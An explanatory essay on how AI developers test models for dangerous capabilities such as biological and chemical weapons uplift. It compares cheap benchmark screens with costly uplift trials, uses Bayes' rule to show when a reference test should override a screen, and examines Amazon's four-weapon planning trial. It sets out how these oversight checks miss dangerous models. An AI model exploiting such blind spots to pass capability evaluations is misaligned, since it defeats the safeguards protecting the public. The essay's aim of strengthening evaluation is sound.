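# When a reference test settles whether an AI model has a dangerous capability

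## Screening tests, reference tests and the decision they serve

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help a person cause severe harm or let the model cause it on its own. Most of this testing concerns biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Companies use the results to decide whether they can go on developing or releasing a model with its existing protections or must add stronger ones first. Realistic tests are slow and expensive, so evaluators usually start with a screening test. This is a cheap, repeatable test, nearly always an automated benchmark, that they use to pick out models for closer study. If the score worries them, they move on to a reference test, whose result they treat as the best available evidence on whether the model has the capability.

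A screening test and a reference test can disagree. In an invented example, a model answers 85% of the questions on a biology benchmark correctly, where specialists average 60%. Its developer then recruits 100 people with no laboratory background and gives them harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for the difficult steps of a dangerous project. Half may use the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. After several weeks, 6 of the 50 people with the model and 5 of the 50 without it have finished the tasks. The model outscored specialists on the benchmark but made no detectable difference to how many beginners succeeded. The trial may not settle whether the model has the dangerous capability.

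The benchmark result may still be useful evidence, even though the trial came much closer to what the developer was worried about. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two real results that raise a similar question. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. Musheno still accepts the first study as evidence about writing protocols, though that is less than evidence about producing anything.

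### What a threshold does

On Musheno's definition, a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm, so a high score on a hard exam is not enough to establish one. He pictures a ladder leading up to a gate, where the gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, such as money, training, equipment or materials, and the model may add more. The same model could bring a well-equipped laboratory to the gate and leave a beginner far below it. A claim that a model has a dangerous capability therefore has to specify the harm and who is attempting it. The invented trial recruited beginners, so it has little bearing on what a trained virologist could do with the same model.

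Developers try to specify the harm and the actor in advance by writing down a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which they (or a law) require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling severe risks, sets two thresholds for each area it tracks. A model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means beyond what that person could have done with the tools available in 2021. A model is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

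Help of this kind comes in degrees. One model might save a novice an afternoon and another a year, with no natural threshold at which the help becomes meaningful. Developers need a yes-or-no answer because they use it to decide whether to release a model or hold it back. Under OpenAI's rules, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI used to have "low" and "medium" levels too, but dropped them in this version because they had played no part in its operations.

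When evaluators set a threshold on a continuous scale of ability, measurement errors matter far more near the threshold than far from it. Evaluators can badly misjudge a model that is well below the threshold and still make the right decision, but a small error near it can reverse the decision. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on how the industry body's members test their models, benchmarks also become less reliable near the threshold, because a small gain in score may correspond to meaningful progress toward it. The Forum adds that working out what level of performance would meaningfully reduce real-world barriers is among the hardest parts of an assessment.

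### Cheap tests first, expensive tests later

OpenAI's procedure has two stages. Before deployment, every model that the framework covers goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests of proxies for the dangerous capability. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached the actual capability threshold. Where OpenAI wants more evidence, it adds "deep dives". These include red-teaming by human experts (deliberate attempts to draw harmful performance out of the model), consultations with specialists, and costly outside studies such as wet-lab trials. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deep dive.

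OpenAI split its tests this way so that testing could keep pace with its models. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the document, the company explained that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Deep dives would check that the automated tests "are measuring the right things". A deep dive therefore supplies evidence about both the model being tested and a benchmark that the company will go on using for other models. If the invented developer believes its trial, it has learned that a score of 85% on that benchmark is less alarming than it looked, at least where beginners are concerned.

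When a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the committee may clear it with no further action. Deep dives will therefore tend to reveal benchmarks that overstate dangerous capabilities more often than ones that understate them, unless the committee also requests deep dives on models that passed.

OpenAI may soon change these arrangements. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says that the company "will evolve" the framework and needs an approach that extends beyond the current one. OpenAI was still using the levels in November 2026, when it rated a model for finding security flaws as Critical, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. It also still follows an initial judgement with further testing. OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, then confirmed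 the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) after gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations.

Practice across the industry is more graded than two stages suggest. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common types of assessment:

- In a relative capability assessment, developers compare a new model with one they have already evaluated. If it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model they judged safe enough to release, they can usually stop. The work is mostly automated and takes days.
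- In a bottleneck assessment, they test for a specific ability whose absence, in the view of domain experts, currently holds attackers back, such as skill in the laboratory. They use benchmarks, red-teaming and sometimes controlled trials. For a model near a threshold this takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the early findings need investigation.
- In a threat simulation assessment, people or models work through a substantial part of a harmful scenario, with safe substitutes for the dangerous parts. For human misuse, evaluators compare how often people succeed with and without the model. The Forum calls such studies "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that running one on every model would be feasible or even informative.

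Developers generally run them in that order, but may also run them side by side or return to an earlier type. The Forum acknowledges that bottleneck assessments and threat simulations overlap. The invented trial could count as either, depending on how much of the feared project its tasks cover.

### How a test can be wrong

Suppose evaluators run a benchmark on 50 models and know which 10 have the capability. Nine of those 10 score above the cut-off, so the benchmark's sensitivity, the share of models with the capability that test positive, is 90%. Of the 40 models without the capability, 30 score below the cut-off, so its specificity, the share of models without the capability that test negative, is 75%.

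The one model with the capability that the screening test missed is a false negative. This could happen if a model knew the answers but its safety training made it refuse to give them. The 10 models that scored high without having the capability are false positives. A model might score high this way because its training data included the benchmark's questions and answers.

Evaluators can trade one error for the other by moving the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more of the capable models but also flags more of the harmless ones. OpenAI wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is another name for sensitivity. Precision, unlike specificity, is the share of flagged models that have the capability, which here is 9 out of 19. The Forum observes that developers may prefer to send too many models on for further assessment, since missing a harmful capability is worse than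 running an extra round of testing. With a screen set up that way, it is normal for a high benchmark score to be followed by an unremarkable trial. In the invented case, this is a reason to believe the trial's result, but only if the trial is sound.

Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, training and effort to get the best performance a model can give. An evaluator who tests a model's hacking skills without letting it run code, for example, will record failures that an attacker with ordinary tools would avoid. OpenAI tests at the highest settings, with a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). It still treats the results of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. The Forum likewise warns that abilities no one can elicit at launch may become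 accessible months later, as outsiders find better prompts and tools.

Uplift is how much a model improves what people can do, compared with other available resources. An uplift trial measures this by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. In the invented trial, 12% of the people with the model finished and 10% of those without it did, so the measured uplift is two percentage points. A benchmark score contains no such comparison, since it describes the model working alone. Both tests could therefore be right. The model may know the material as well as the benchmark suggests, while beginners fail to turn its knowledge into finished work.

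In the example of the 50 models, the evaluators knew which 10 had the capability. Real evaluators don't know this, so to say that a benchmark produced a false positive, they need to compare it with another test, which they choose as the reference. "Reference" describes a test's role in an investigation, so a reference test can still be wrong, and the same test can change roles. A bottleneck assessment is the reference when a developer uses it to follow up a worrying benchmark comparison, and it becomes the screen when its result leads to a threat simulation.

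Threat simulations are a good candidate for the reference test because, in the Forum's view, they are the most direct measure of risk widely available. The Forum also lists ways they mislead. A negative result may come from the design of the experiment or from statistical noise, and a slightly different scenario or a larger sample might have revealed an effect. Success in a trial can also overstate the danger outside it, because organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find unaided.

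### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether the question about the hypothetical model is settled may want to know whether the model has the capability, whether the evidence is good enough to act on, or whether more testing is worthwhile. Much disagreement about test results comes from people answering one of these questions as if it were another.

Whether a model has a dangerous capability is a question of fact about the model and the people who might use it. Tests rarely settle that question, but they can raise or lower the probability that the model has the capability, and Bayes' rule specifies by how much.

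Whether the evidence is good enough to act on also depends on the consequences of a mistake. A small remaining chance that the model helps beginners might be tolerable if the developer can monitor every user and withdraw access quickly. The same chance looks worse if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, because the developer cannot take them back. Developers can also act before the facts are settled. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before any formal finding. Some developers go further and make a precautionary designation, treating a model as over the threshold because they cannot rule out that it is.

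For this decision, more testing is worth doing only if some possible result would change what the developer does. The Forum describes developers who adopt safeguards that would suffice across the whole range of plausible capability levels and continue detailed assessment alongside a limited release. If such a developer plans to keep those safeguards whatever the result of a second trial, the trial has no bearing on this release, though the developer may still learn something from it about its benchmark or the next model.

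A developer could reasonably conclude that the invented model probably gives beginners no meaningful help, but that a trial of 100 people is too small to justify releasing it without extra safeguards. It could also reasonably decide to pay for a larger trial, because a clear result would let it relax those safeguards. Another developer that has the same data but plans to keep its safeguards regardless could stop testing now, without settling whether the model meaningfully helps beginners.

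## What a reference test has to measure

A reference test can settle only claims about what it measures, however large or well run it is. Suppose the invented developer repeats its laboratory trial with 2,000 beginners, and the people with the model again do no better than the people without it. That would be good evidence that the model does not help beginners with those laboratory tasks, but the developer would still know little about whether it helps beginners plan a project before they enter a laboratory.

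Evaluators therefore need to start from the claim. In biology, most developers now make roughly the same claim. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a convergence on "non-expert uplift", where a model crosses the threshold if its help meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time a low-skilled attacker would traditionally need. Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is similar. A model crosses it by giving "expert-level, interactive instruction" that provides material uplift beyond public research and tools and would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon.

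A test can measure one part of that definition well and miss the rest. An expert who reads the model's answers can judge whether the instruction is expert-level, but can't tell from the answers alone how much a non-expert would gain from them.

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) proposes a way to check whether a test measures the intended capability before anyone runs it. Evaluators first specify the capability, then work out what it requires, and only then ask whether the test can distinguish it from simpler behaviour that would earn the same score. Kalaitzidis also wants tests to detect the underlying mechanism, so that a system can't pass by imitating it. Tests for dangerous capabilities don't need to do this, because advice that works is just as useful to an attacker whether the model understands virology or has memorised it. Evaluators can still follow the three steps without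 requiring tests to detect the mechanism.

### From exam questions to the laboratory

The Frontier Model Forum sorts biological tests into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies with people. Benchmarks range from exam questions to tasks the model carries out itself, and controlled studies range from written plans to laboratory work.

Tests made of knowledge questions are the easiest to run. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 29% on a test of troubleshooting difficult virology protocols, where expert virologists average 22.1% even with internet access. Yet an outside contractor's study with nearly 800 participants placed the model below the risk threshold for biological weapons. Whoever writes an exam question has already identified the problem and put it into words,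 whereas a beginner in a laboratory may not know what to ask.

The contractor did find that the model improved the technical side of planning an attack with a radiological weapon, one that spreads radioactive material. None of the benchmarks that Krishna and colleagues list covers radiological weapons. If Amazon had relied on those benchmarks to decide what to study further, it would have had no reason to study this risk.

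In agentic tasks, the model has to do the work itself, using software tools over many steps. The same Amazon model scored above 85% on two tests of cybersecurity knowledge but no higher than 15% on a set of 40 practical hacking challenges. In biology, SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes agents that can use protein-design software but apply their knowledge inconsistently across a longer workflow. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, reports that other agents beat the median human expert on tasks that included designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory equipment.

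Agentic tasks leave out the person who would use the model. That is a serious gap if the claim is about novices, but it may not matter for other claims. An agentic test comes closer than any trial with novices to measuring whether a model could reach OpenAI's Critical level in biology by the fully autonomous route.

Expert red-teaming involves a person, but usually a specialist, who is a poor stand-in for a novice because they ask better questions and notice when an answer is wrong. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that these exercises tend to end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't show whether a user could have acted on it. Red teams also rarely check what a motivated person could have achieved with an ordinary search engine.

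Planning trials provide that comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. Outside graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric.

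A plan that scores well on paper may still fail. In a later virology trial by Anthropic, unassisted participants averaged 0.27 and those using its model Mythos Preview averaged 0.68, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the company's published test results. The assisted plans still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures each.

To find out whether people can carry out a plan, evaluators have to let them try. The results can differ greatly from those of digital tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* contrasts a study in which novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks with the 153-person laboratory trial, which found no comparable benefit. But participants in physical trials work on harmless substitutes, which may be easier to handle than the dangerous material.

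### Amazon's trial of four weapon types

In July 2026 Amazon published one of the largest planning trials so far, in which 527 non-experts, by its count, wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers excluded people expert enough to manage without the model. Except in the nuclear part, they also excluded people with no technical education, who could not have acted on the model's guidance. The nuclear scenario involved smuggling material and needed no scientific background.

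For each weapon type, the researchers formed three groups. The first wrote plans without the model, using public resources such as the internet. The second wrote plans with the model. The third wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on a second day. The researchers measured "generative uplift" by comparing the plans written from scratch with the model against all the plans written without it. They measured "revisionist uplift" by comparing the third group's revised plans with its originals.

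At least two technical experts and two specialists in how terrorists and criminals operate graded each plan, without knowing whether the model had contributed. They scored every stage for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. They also estimated the probability that the whole plan would work.

To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when researchers run many of them. It also had to be at least 10% of the scale's range, so an improvement of half a point on a ten-point scale would not count, even if it was statistically significant. The same measure had to meet both conditions in both comparisons.

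The researchers set further criteria for the plans written or revised with the model. For expert-level instruction, graders had to judge at least 10% of the sampled material to be at least as good as an expert's work. More than 70% of the plans had to involve at least one piece of concrete technical instruction from the model, and the plans for every weapon type easily exceeded that threshold. For reliability, the graders' estimates of success had to exceed a cut-off based on past plots or thefts.

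| Weapon type | Expert-level rating (cut-off 10%) | Estimated chance of delivery (cut-off) | Estimated chance of mass casualties (cut-off) | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed | No |

Ratings for expert-level instruction exceeded the criterion for all four weapon types, but Amazon found material uplift for only one. The ratings for chemical and radiological plans were almost identical, so no one could have used them to tell where the model made a difference. The researchers applied the criterion only to plans made with the model's help, so exceeding it does not rule out that people with only the internet could have written plans just as good.

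The verdict depended on uplift because Amazon's threshold concerns what a model adds to public resources, and only the comparison with unassisted plans measures that. Expert-level instruction is one of several requirements in the threshold, so a model can provide it without meeting the threshold. Amazon's researchers describe such instruction as a baseline capability and "not a differentiator".

In response to the radiological result, Amazon trained the model against the kinds of help the trial had identified, updated its content filters and tested again. The model no longer exceeded the criteria. The retest covered the model with its new protections in place, so it doesn't show that the underlying knowledge is gone.

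### How far the verdict holds

Nobody carried out any of the plans, since doing so would have been unethical. The probabilities in the table are therefore expert guesses, as Amazon's researchers acknowledge. They told graders to score each stage as if all the earlier stages had succeeded. Graders could also give high marks to brief notes if they were fairly sure the writer could have supplied the missing detail. That is reasonable when participants are short of time, but a score then partly reflects what the grader assumed the writer knew. The trial supports claims about the quality of plans much better than a claim that someone could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon.

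The requirement for uplift in both comparisons is harder to defend, because an attacker needs only one kind of help. A model that was very good at writing plans from scratch but useless at revising them would pass as harmless. Amazon's researchers say the requirement protects against mistaking noise for a real improvement, and it does. But they also conclude that writing a plan and improving one are fundamentally different, and report that for at least one weapon type the two comparisons moved significantly in opposite directions. For chemical weapons, the model did improve the operational side of revised plans, but this did not count as material uplift.

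The rule also makes real effects easier to miss. For example, if each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction lowers the chance further. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such strict corrections can hide real risks, and recommend reporting results with and without them.

The 10% requirement, which means ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%, can exclude large relative increases in the risk of rare events. If a model raised the chance of mass casualties from 3% to 12% (invented figures), the risk would quadruple, but the increase would be too small to count. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to measure uplift as a ratio, dividing the result with the model by the result without it, which would give 4 here. But ratios are unreliable in small trials. If one person in 50 succeeds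 with the model and nobody succeeds without it, that one success makes the ratio infinite.

The lack of a comparison group for the revised plans probably exaggerated the model's effect. People had a second four-hour session to revise their plans with the model, but no one spent four hours revising plans without it, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

Amazon's researchers based several of the cut-offs on judgement. They chose the 10% bar for expert-level instruction and the 70% bar for concrete instruction after discussions with specialists. The reliability cut-offs come from historical records, but some of those records are thin. The 7% cut-off for delivering a radiological weapon rests on 3 successes among 42 plots. The method also sets a higher bar for weapons that past attackers managed to use more often. The chemical plans reached 11%, far below the 55% cut-off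 for chemical delivery but above the radiological one. These different cut-offs didn't decide the chemical verdict, because the plans had already failed on material uplift, but they make the reliability results hard to compare across weapon types.

Some figures in the paper do not agree:

- The text gives 527 as the number of participants in one place and of usable "red teams" in another, while the group sizes in the results table add up to 531.
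- The researchers count 67 expert graders in their conclusion, but elsewhere list 46 technical and 32 operational experts, which makes 78. The difference of 11 disappears if the same 11 people graded both radiological and nuclear plans, and the paper does say that those two panels largely overlapped.
- A note under the results table attaches the 70% cut-off to reliability, although the text and the table of cut-offs make clear that it belongs to concrete instruction.

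These look like slips, and none of them changes which weapon type passed. The radiological finding has a more important gap. The table marks the criterion as met, but the written results describe significant generative uplift on technical measures without describing the matching revisionist uplift that the rule requires.

It is also unclear how final Amazon meant its finding to be. The abstract refers to "confirmed material uplift", but in the results section the researchers treat the radiological finding as a signal that calls for mitigation and retesting. Elsewhere, they describe the result as below the threshold overall but slightly above it for radiological weapons. Krishna and colleagues also reported an overall result below the threshold, for what looks like the same exercise, although the number of participants differs. But Amazon's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", meaning any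 one of the four types, so it is hard to see why reassuring results for the other three should offset a worrying one for radiological weapons.

The radiological finding, if it did pass both comparisons, is still more reliable than the three negative findings, because the rule made material uplift difficult to find. It was good enough as a screening result to justify new safeguards. The negative findings would be weak grounds for removing safeguards, since a rule this strict could easily have missed a real effect.

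### The case for harder tests

Easy tests are informative mainly when a model fails them. If a model can't answer basic questions about virology, it probably can't teach anyone to make a virus. A model that answers them correctly may or may not be dangerous, so evaluators build a harder test, and before long a new model passes that one too. The risk is that models will match experts on every available test while the people who would have to delay a release still find the evidence too weak to justify doing so.

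Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make a strong argument that their risks in this area are low. It does not think the results are strong evidence that the risks are high, either.

One option is for developers and outside experts to agree on a test before any model has passed it. The test would have to be realistic enough that a positive result would justify expensive precautions. For example, non-experts might get several months, a budget and a basic laboratory to complete a harmless biological project from start to finish. Half would have the model, half would have only the internet, and anyone who succeeded would win a large prize. Critics who thought the project too easy or the laboratory too well equipped would have to say so while the organisers could still change the design.

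Even then, people might disagree about whether a 5% success rate was alarming or whether it would take 50%. They would also need to decide what to do if both groups did very well. That would be alarming in itself, but it would mean the model added little, so restricting it would do little to reduce the danger.

One objection to testing with people is that it takes too long. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that large studies can take months, while developers update their models far more often. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial and found that the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Cost and ethics are obstacles too. Organisers can never let volunteers make the dangerous thing, so volunteers make a substitute, and a sceptic can always object that the substitute was easier to make.

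Vaccaro and colleagues suggest ways to reduce both problems. To validate a substitute task, researchers would show that performance on it predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining at least 25% of the variation in new data. That is a modest standard, since up to three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. To save time, they would use past trials to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then forecast each new model's uplift from its scores. They would run full trials only as spot checks or when a forecast crossed a set level. This method assumes that the relationship holds for new models, and there are still few trials to estimate it from.

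The objection about speed is a good argument against running the hardest test on every model, but a much weaker one against designing the test and agreeing in advance on what its results would mean. Developers could do that work once, revise it as models change, and save the test for a model whose quicker tests did not settle an important decision.

### A checklist

Before running a reference test, evaluators should be able to write down the following:

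- Target: which harmful outcome the test is about, which steps towards it the test covers, and which it leaves out. Amazon's trial covered planning for four weapon types but no physical work.
- Population: whose ability the test measures. A result for complete beginners may not hold even for people with some university training in biology, who could benefit more because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.
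- Baseline: what the comparison group may use, and for how long. If one group gets a second day to revise its work with the model, another should get a second day without it. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend having the model do the task alone, to show whether the participants contribute anything or merely pass on its output.
- Elicitation: which version of the model participants use, with what tools and safeguards, and how much practice they get. A trial in which people meet an unfamiliar model for a few hours may understate what a determined user could do after months.
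- Decision rule: which result would count as crossing the threshold, how large an effect has to be, how to combine several measures or weapon types, and what the developer will do in each case. Amazon's figures could support very different headlines. Judged on expert-level instruction alone, the model exceeded the criterion for four weapon types. Under the full set of criteria it did so for one, and in the overall summary it stayed below the threshold. A developer that chose among these after seeing the data could justify almost any decision.

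## When a reference result should override a screening result

The invented developer has a worrying benchmark score and an unremarkable trial result. It could weigh the two together, or it could let the trial override the benchmark, which means acting on the trial alone. The trial being more accurate overall isn't enough to justify an override, because one test can be right far more often than another and still be worse at detecting dangerous models. A developer that wants to dismiss the benchmark's alarm is relying on the trial to detect a dangerous model.

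### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule specifies how far a test result should move a probability. Call a model "dangerous" if it has the capability and "harmless" if it does not. The probability that a model is dangerous, given that it tested positive, is

P(dangerous | positive) = P(dangerous) × P(positive | dangerous) / P(positive)

where the vertical bar means "given". The same rule holds for harmless models:

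P(harmless | positive) = P(harmless) × P(positive | harmless) / P(positive)

Dividing the equation for dangerous models by the one for harmless models removes P(positive) and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the model is dangerous divided by the probability that it is harmless, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is harmless. This equals sensitivity/(1 − specificity) for a positive result and (1 − sensitivity)/specificity for a negative one. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability. Doctors have long read test results this way, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same rule to safety tests of AI models.

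Suppose the developer thinks, before any testing, that its model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Its screen has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. (These figures, and those for the reference test below, are invented.) A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, so it raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.79 and the probability from 20% to 44%.

If 1,000 of 5,000 models like this one were dangerous, the screen would flag 950 of those 1,000. It would also flag 1,200 of the 4,000 harmless models, so only 44% of the 2,150 flagged models would be dangerous.

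Even with an excellent test, many positive results can be false if the condition is rare enough. Galli, Regine and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Different approaches to HIV confirmation* that screening 10,000 people in Italy, where about 0.3% have HIV, would give roughly 50 positive results. The screening tests have a specificity of about 99.8%, yet around 20 of those 50 people would not have the virus. Laboratories therefore confirm every positive screen with another test.

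### A better test with a weaker negative

The developer's reference test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.02, or 40. If the screen was also positive, this result raises the probability that the model has the dangerous capability from 44% to 97%, and few people would still dispute that the model is dangerous.

A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.98, or about 0.2, and lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 44% to 14%. In the imaginary population, the reference test misses 190 of the 950 dangerous models that the screen flagged and clears 1,176 of the 1,200 harmless ones. If a developer released every model that the screen flagged and the reference test cleared, about one in seven would be dangerous.

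If evaluators ran the reference test on all 5,000 models, it would classify 94% of them correctly, against 75% for the screen. It is more accurate only because it flags fewer harmless models. It would miss 200 of the 1,000 dangerous models, while the screen misses only 50. A developer who uses a negative reference result to dismiss a positive screen is therefore relying on the reference test to detect dangerous models, which it does less well than the screen.

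In one sense the negative result cancels the positive screen, since 14% is lower than the 20% the developer started with, but this depends on the reference test's sensitivity. If the sensitivity were 60% instead of 80%, the reference test would still be right about 90% of the time, but a negative result after a positive screen would leave the probability at 24%, higher than before the developer ran either test. With the screen in this example, the reference test needs a sensitivity of about 69% to bring the probability back to 20%.

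Getting the probability back to 20% achieves little, because at 20% the developer thought the model worth testing. Suppose the developer wants the probability below 1%, which means odds below 1/99. After the positive screen the odds are 0.79, so the negative result needs a likelihood ratio below about 0.013. With a specificity of 98%, the reference test can miss no more than 1.25% of dangerous models, so it needs a sensitivity of about 98.8%. In the imaginary population, it could miss at most 11 of the 950 dangerous models that the screen flagged, whereas the actual test misses 190. Better specificity would hardly help, since even a test that never flagged a harmless model would need a sensitivity of 98.7%.

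*Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison*, a study of tests for a grapevine disease, uses a common scale for likelihood ratios. Ratios above 10 or below 0.1 produce large and often conclusive changes in probability, while those between 0.2 and 0.5 produce small ones. On that scale, a positive reference result (40) is often conclusive, but a negative one (0.204) falls just inside the range for small changes. A negative screening result (0.07) would be stronger evidence that a model is harmless.

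Medical students learn the rule of thumb "SNOUT": a **s**ensitive test, when **n**egative, rules **out** the disease. Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019), in *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, object that sensitivity and specificity don't directly answer the clinician's question, which is how likely the disease is given the result. The rule also ignores specificity, which is half of the likelihood ratio. Kaur gives invented figures for two red-teaming procedures that each draw harmful output from 90% of unsafe models. The first also draws it from 10% of acceptable models, and the second from 85%. If a model had a 44% chance of being unsafe before testing, a negative result would lower that to 8% with the first procedure but only to 35% with the second. If a red team is so aggressive, or its scoring so loose, that it nearly always reports harm, an occasional negative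 result is not very informative.

The starting probability matters too, and in practice it is a judgement. Two careful people who had seen the same earlier models could easily disagree about it.

| Probability before testing | After a positive screen | If the reference test is then positive | If the reference test is then negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 87% | 3% |
| 20% | 44% | 97% | 14% |
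| 50% | 76% | 99% | 39% |

They would nearly agree after two positive results, but would still disagree widely after a positive screen and a negative reference result. In the second case, only someone who started with a probability below about 1.5% would end below 1%.

HIV laboratories have dealt with this problem for decades. The traditional confirmatory test, the immunoblot, almost never gives a false positive, but it is worse than modern screening tests at detecting a recent infection because it detects a type of antibody that appears later. Galli and colleagues surveyed 31 Italian laboratories and found that 24 of them use an immunoblot to follow up a positive screen, some after repeating the screen. These laboratories report an infection if the immunoblot is positive, but if it is negative they test for the virus's genetic material, because a recent infection would explain both the positive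 screen and the negative immunoblot.

Eleven of those 24 laboratories do allow one kind of negative override. They first repeat the screen with a kit from a different manufacturer, and if the result is negative, they report the person as uninfected. Galli and colleagues warn that this procedure can miss people in the earliest stage of infection if the second kit is less sensitive than the first.

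### Two positives or one

Developers could avoid arguing about each disagreement by adopting a fixed rule. They could treat a model as dangerous only if both tests are positive, a rule nicknamed "believe the negative" in medicine, or if either is, nicknamed "believe the positive" (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*).

If the tests err independently, the "both positive" rule flags a dangerous model only when both tests detect it, so its sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. It flags a harmless model only when both tests give false positives, so its specificity is 1 − (0.30 × 0.02), or 99.4%. The "either positive" rule misses a dangerous model only when both tests miss it, so its sensitivity is 1 − (0.05 × 0.20), or 99%. But it clears a harmless model only when both tests are negative, so its specificity falls to 0.70 × 0.98, or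 68.6%.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed (of 1,000) | Harmless models flagged (of 4,000) | Reference tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 50 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Reference test alone | 200 | 80 | 5,000 |
| Both positive | 240 | 24 | 2,150 |
| Either positive | 10 | 1,256 | 2,850 |

The "both positive" rule makes few mistakes, and nearly all of them are dangerous models that it fails to restrict. The "either positive" rule makes nearly five times as many, nearly all of them harmless models that it restricts.

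A developer can end up with the "both positive" rule without choosing it, if it runs reference tests only on the models that its screen flags and then goes by the reference result. This is a natural way to save money, and OpenAI's two-stage procedure would amount to the same rule if its committee always cleared a model after a reassuring deep dive. In the example, a developer that used the screen alone would miss 50 dangerous models. Adding 2,150 reference tests, each more accurate than the screen, would greatly reduce false alarms but raise the number of missed dangerous models to 240.

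Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006), in *Comparative accuracy*, describe three roles for a new medical test: replacing an existing test, sorting patients before it, or adding to it. They argue that researchers should compare a new test with the existing tests or sequence of tests, since comparing it only with a reference standard doesn't show what adopting it would change. The same reasoning applies to letting a reference test override a screen for dangerous capabilities. A developer told that its reference test is 94% accurate and its screen 75% accurate would probably let the reference test decide. It might hesitate if it knew that this would increase the number of dangerous models it missed from 50 to 240.

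A developer could also do without a fixed rule and look at each combination of results separately:

| Screen | Reference test | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 760 | 24 | 97% |
| Positive | Negative | 190 | 1,176 | 14% |
| Negative | Positive | 40 | 56 | 42% |
| Negative | Negative | 10 | 2,744 | 0.4% |

The developer would then clear a model if the probability that it has the capability was low enough to accept, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A developer that could accept at most 5% would clear only the models with two negatives, which is the "either positive" rule. One that could accept up to 50% would restrict only the models with two positives. Overriding means following the reference test whatever the screen found, and it makes sense only if the highest probability the developer can accept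 is between 14% and 42%. Accepting that much risk might be reasonable for a minor fault in a product, but it is hard to imagine a developer defending a 14% chance of releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons.

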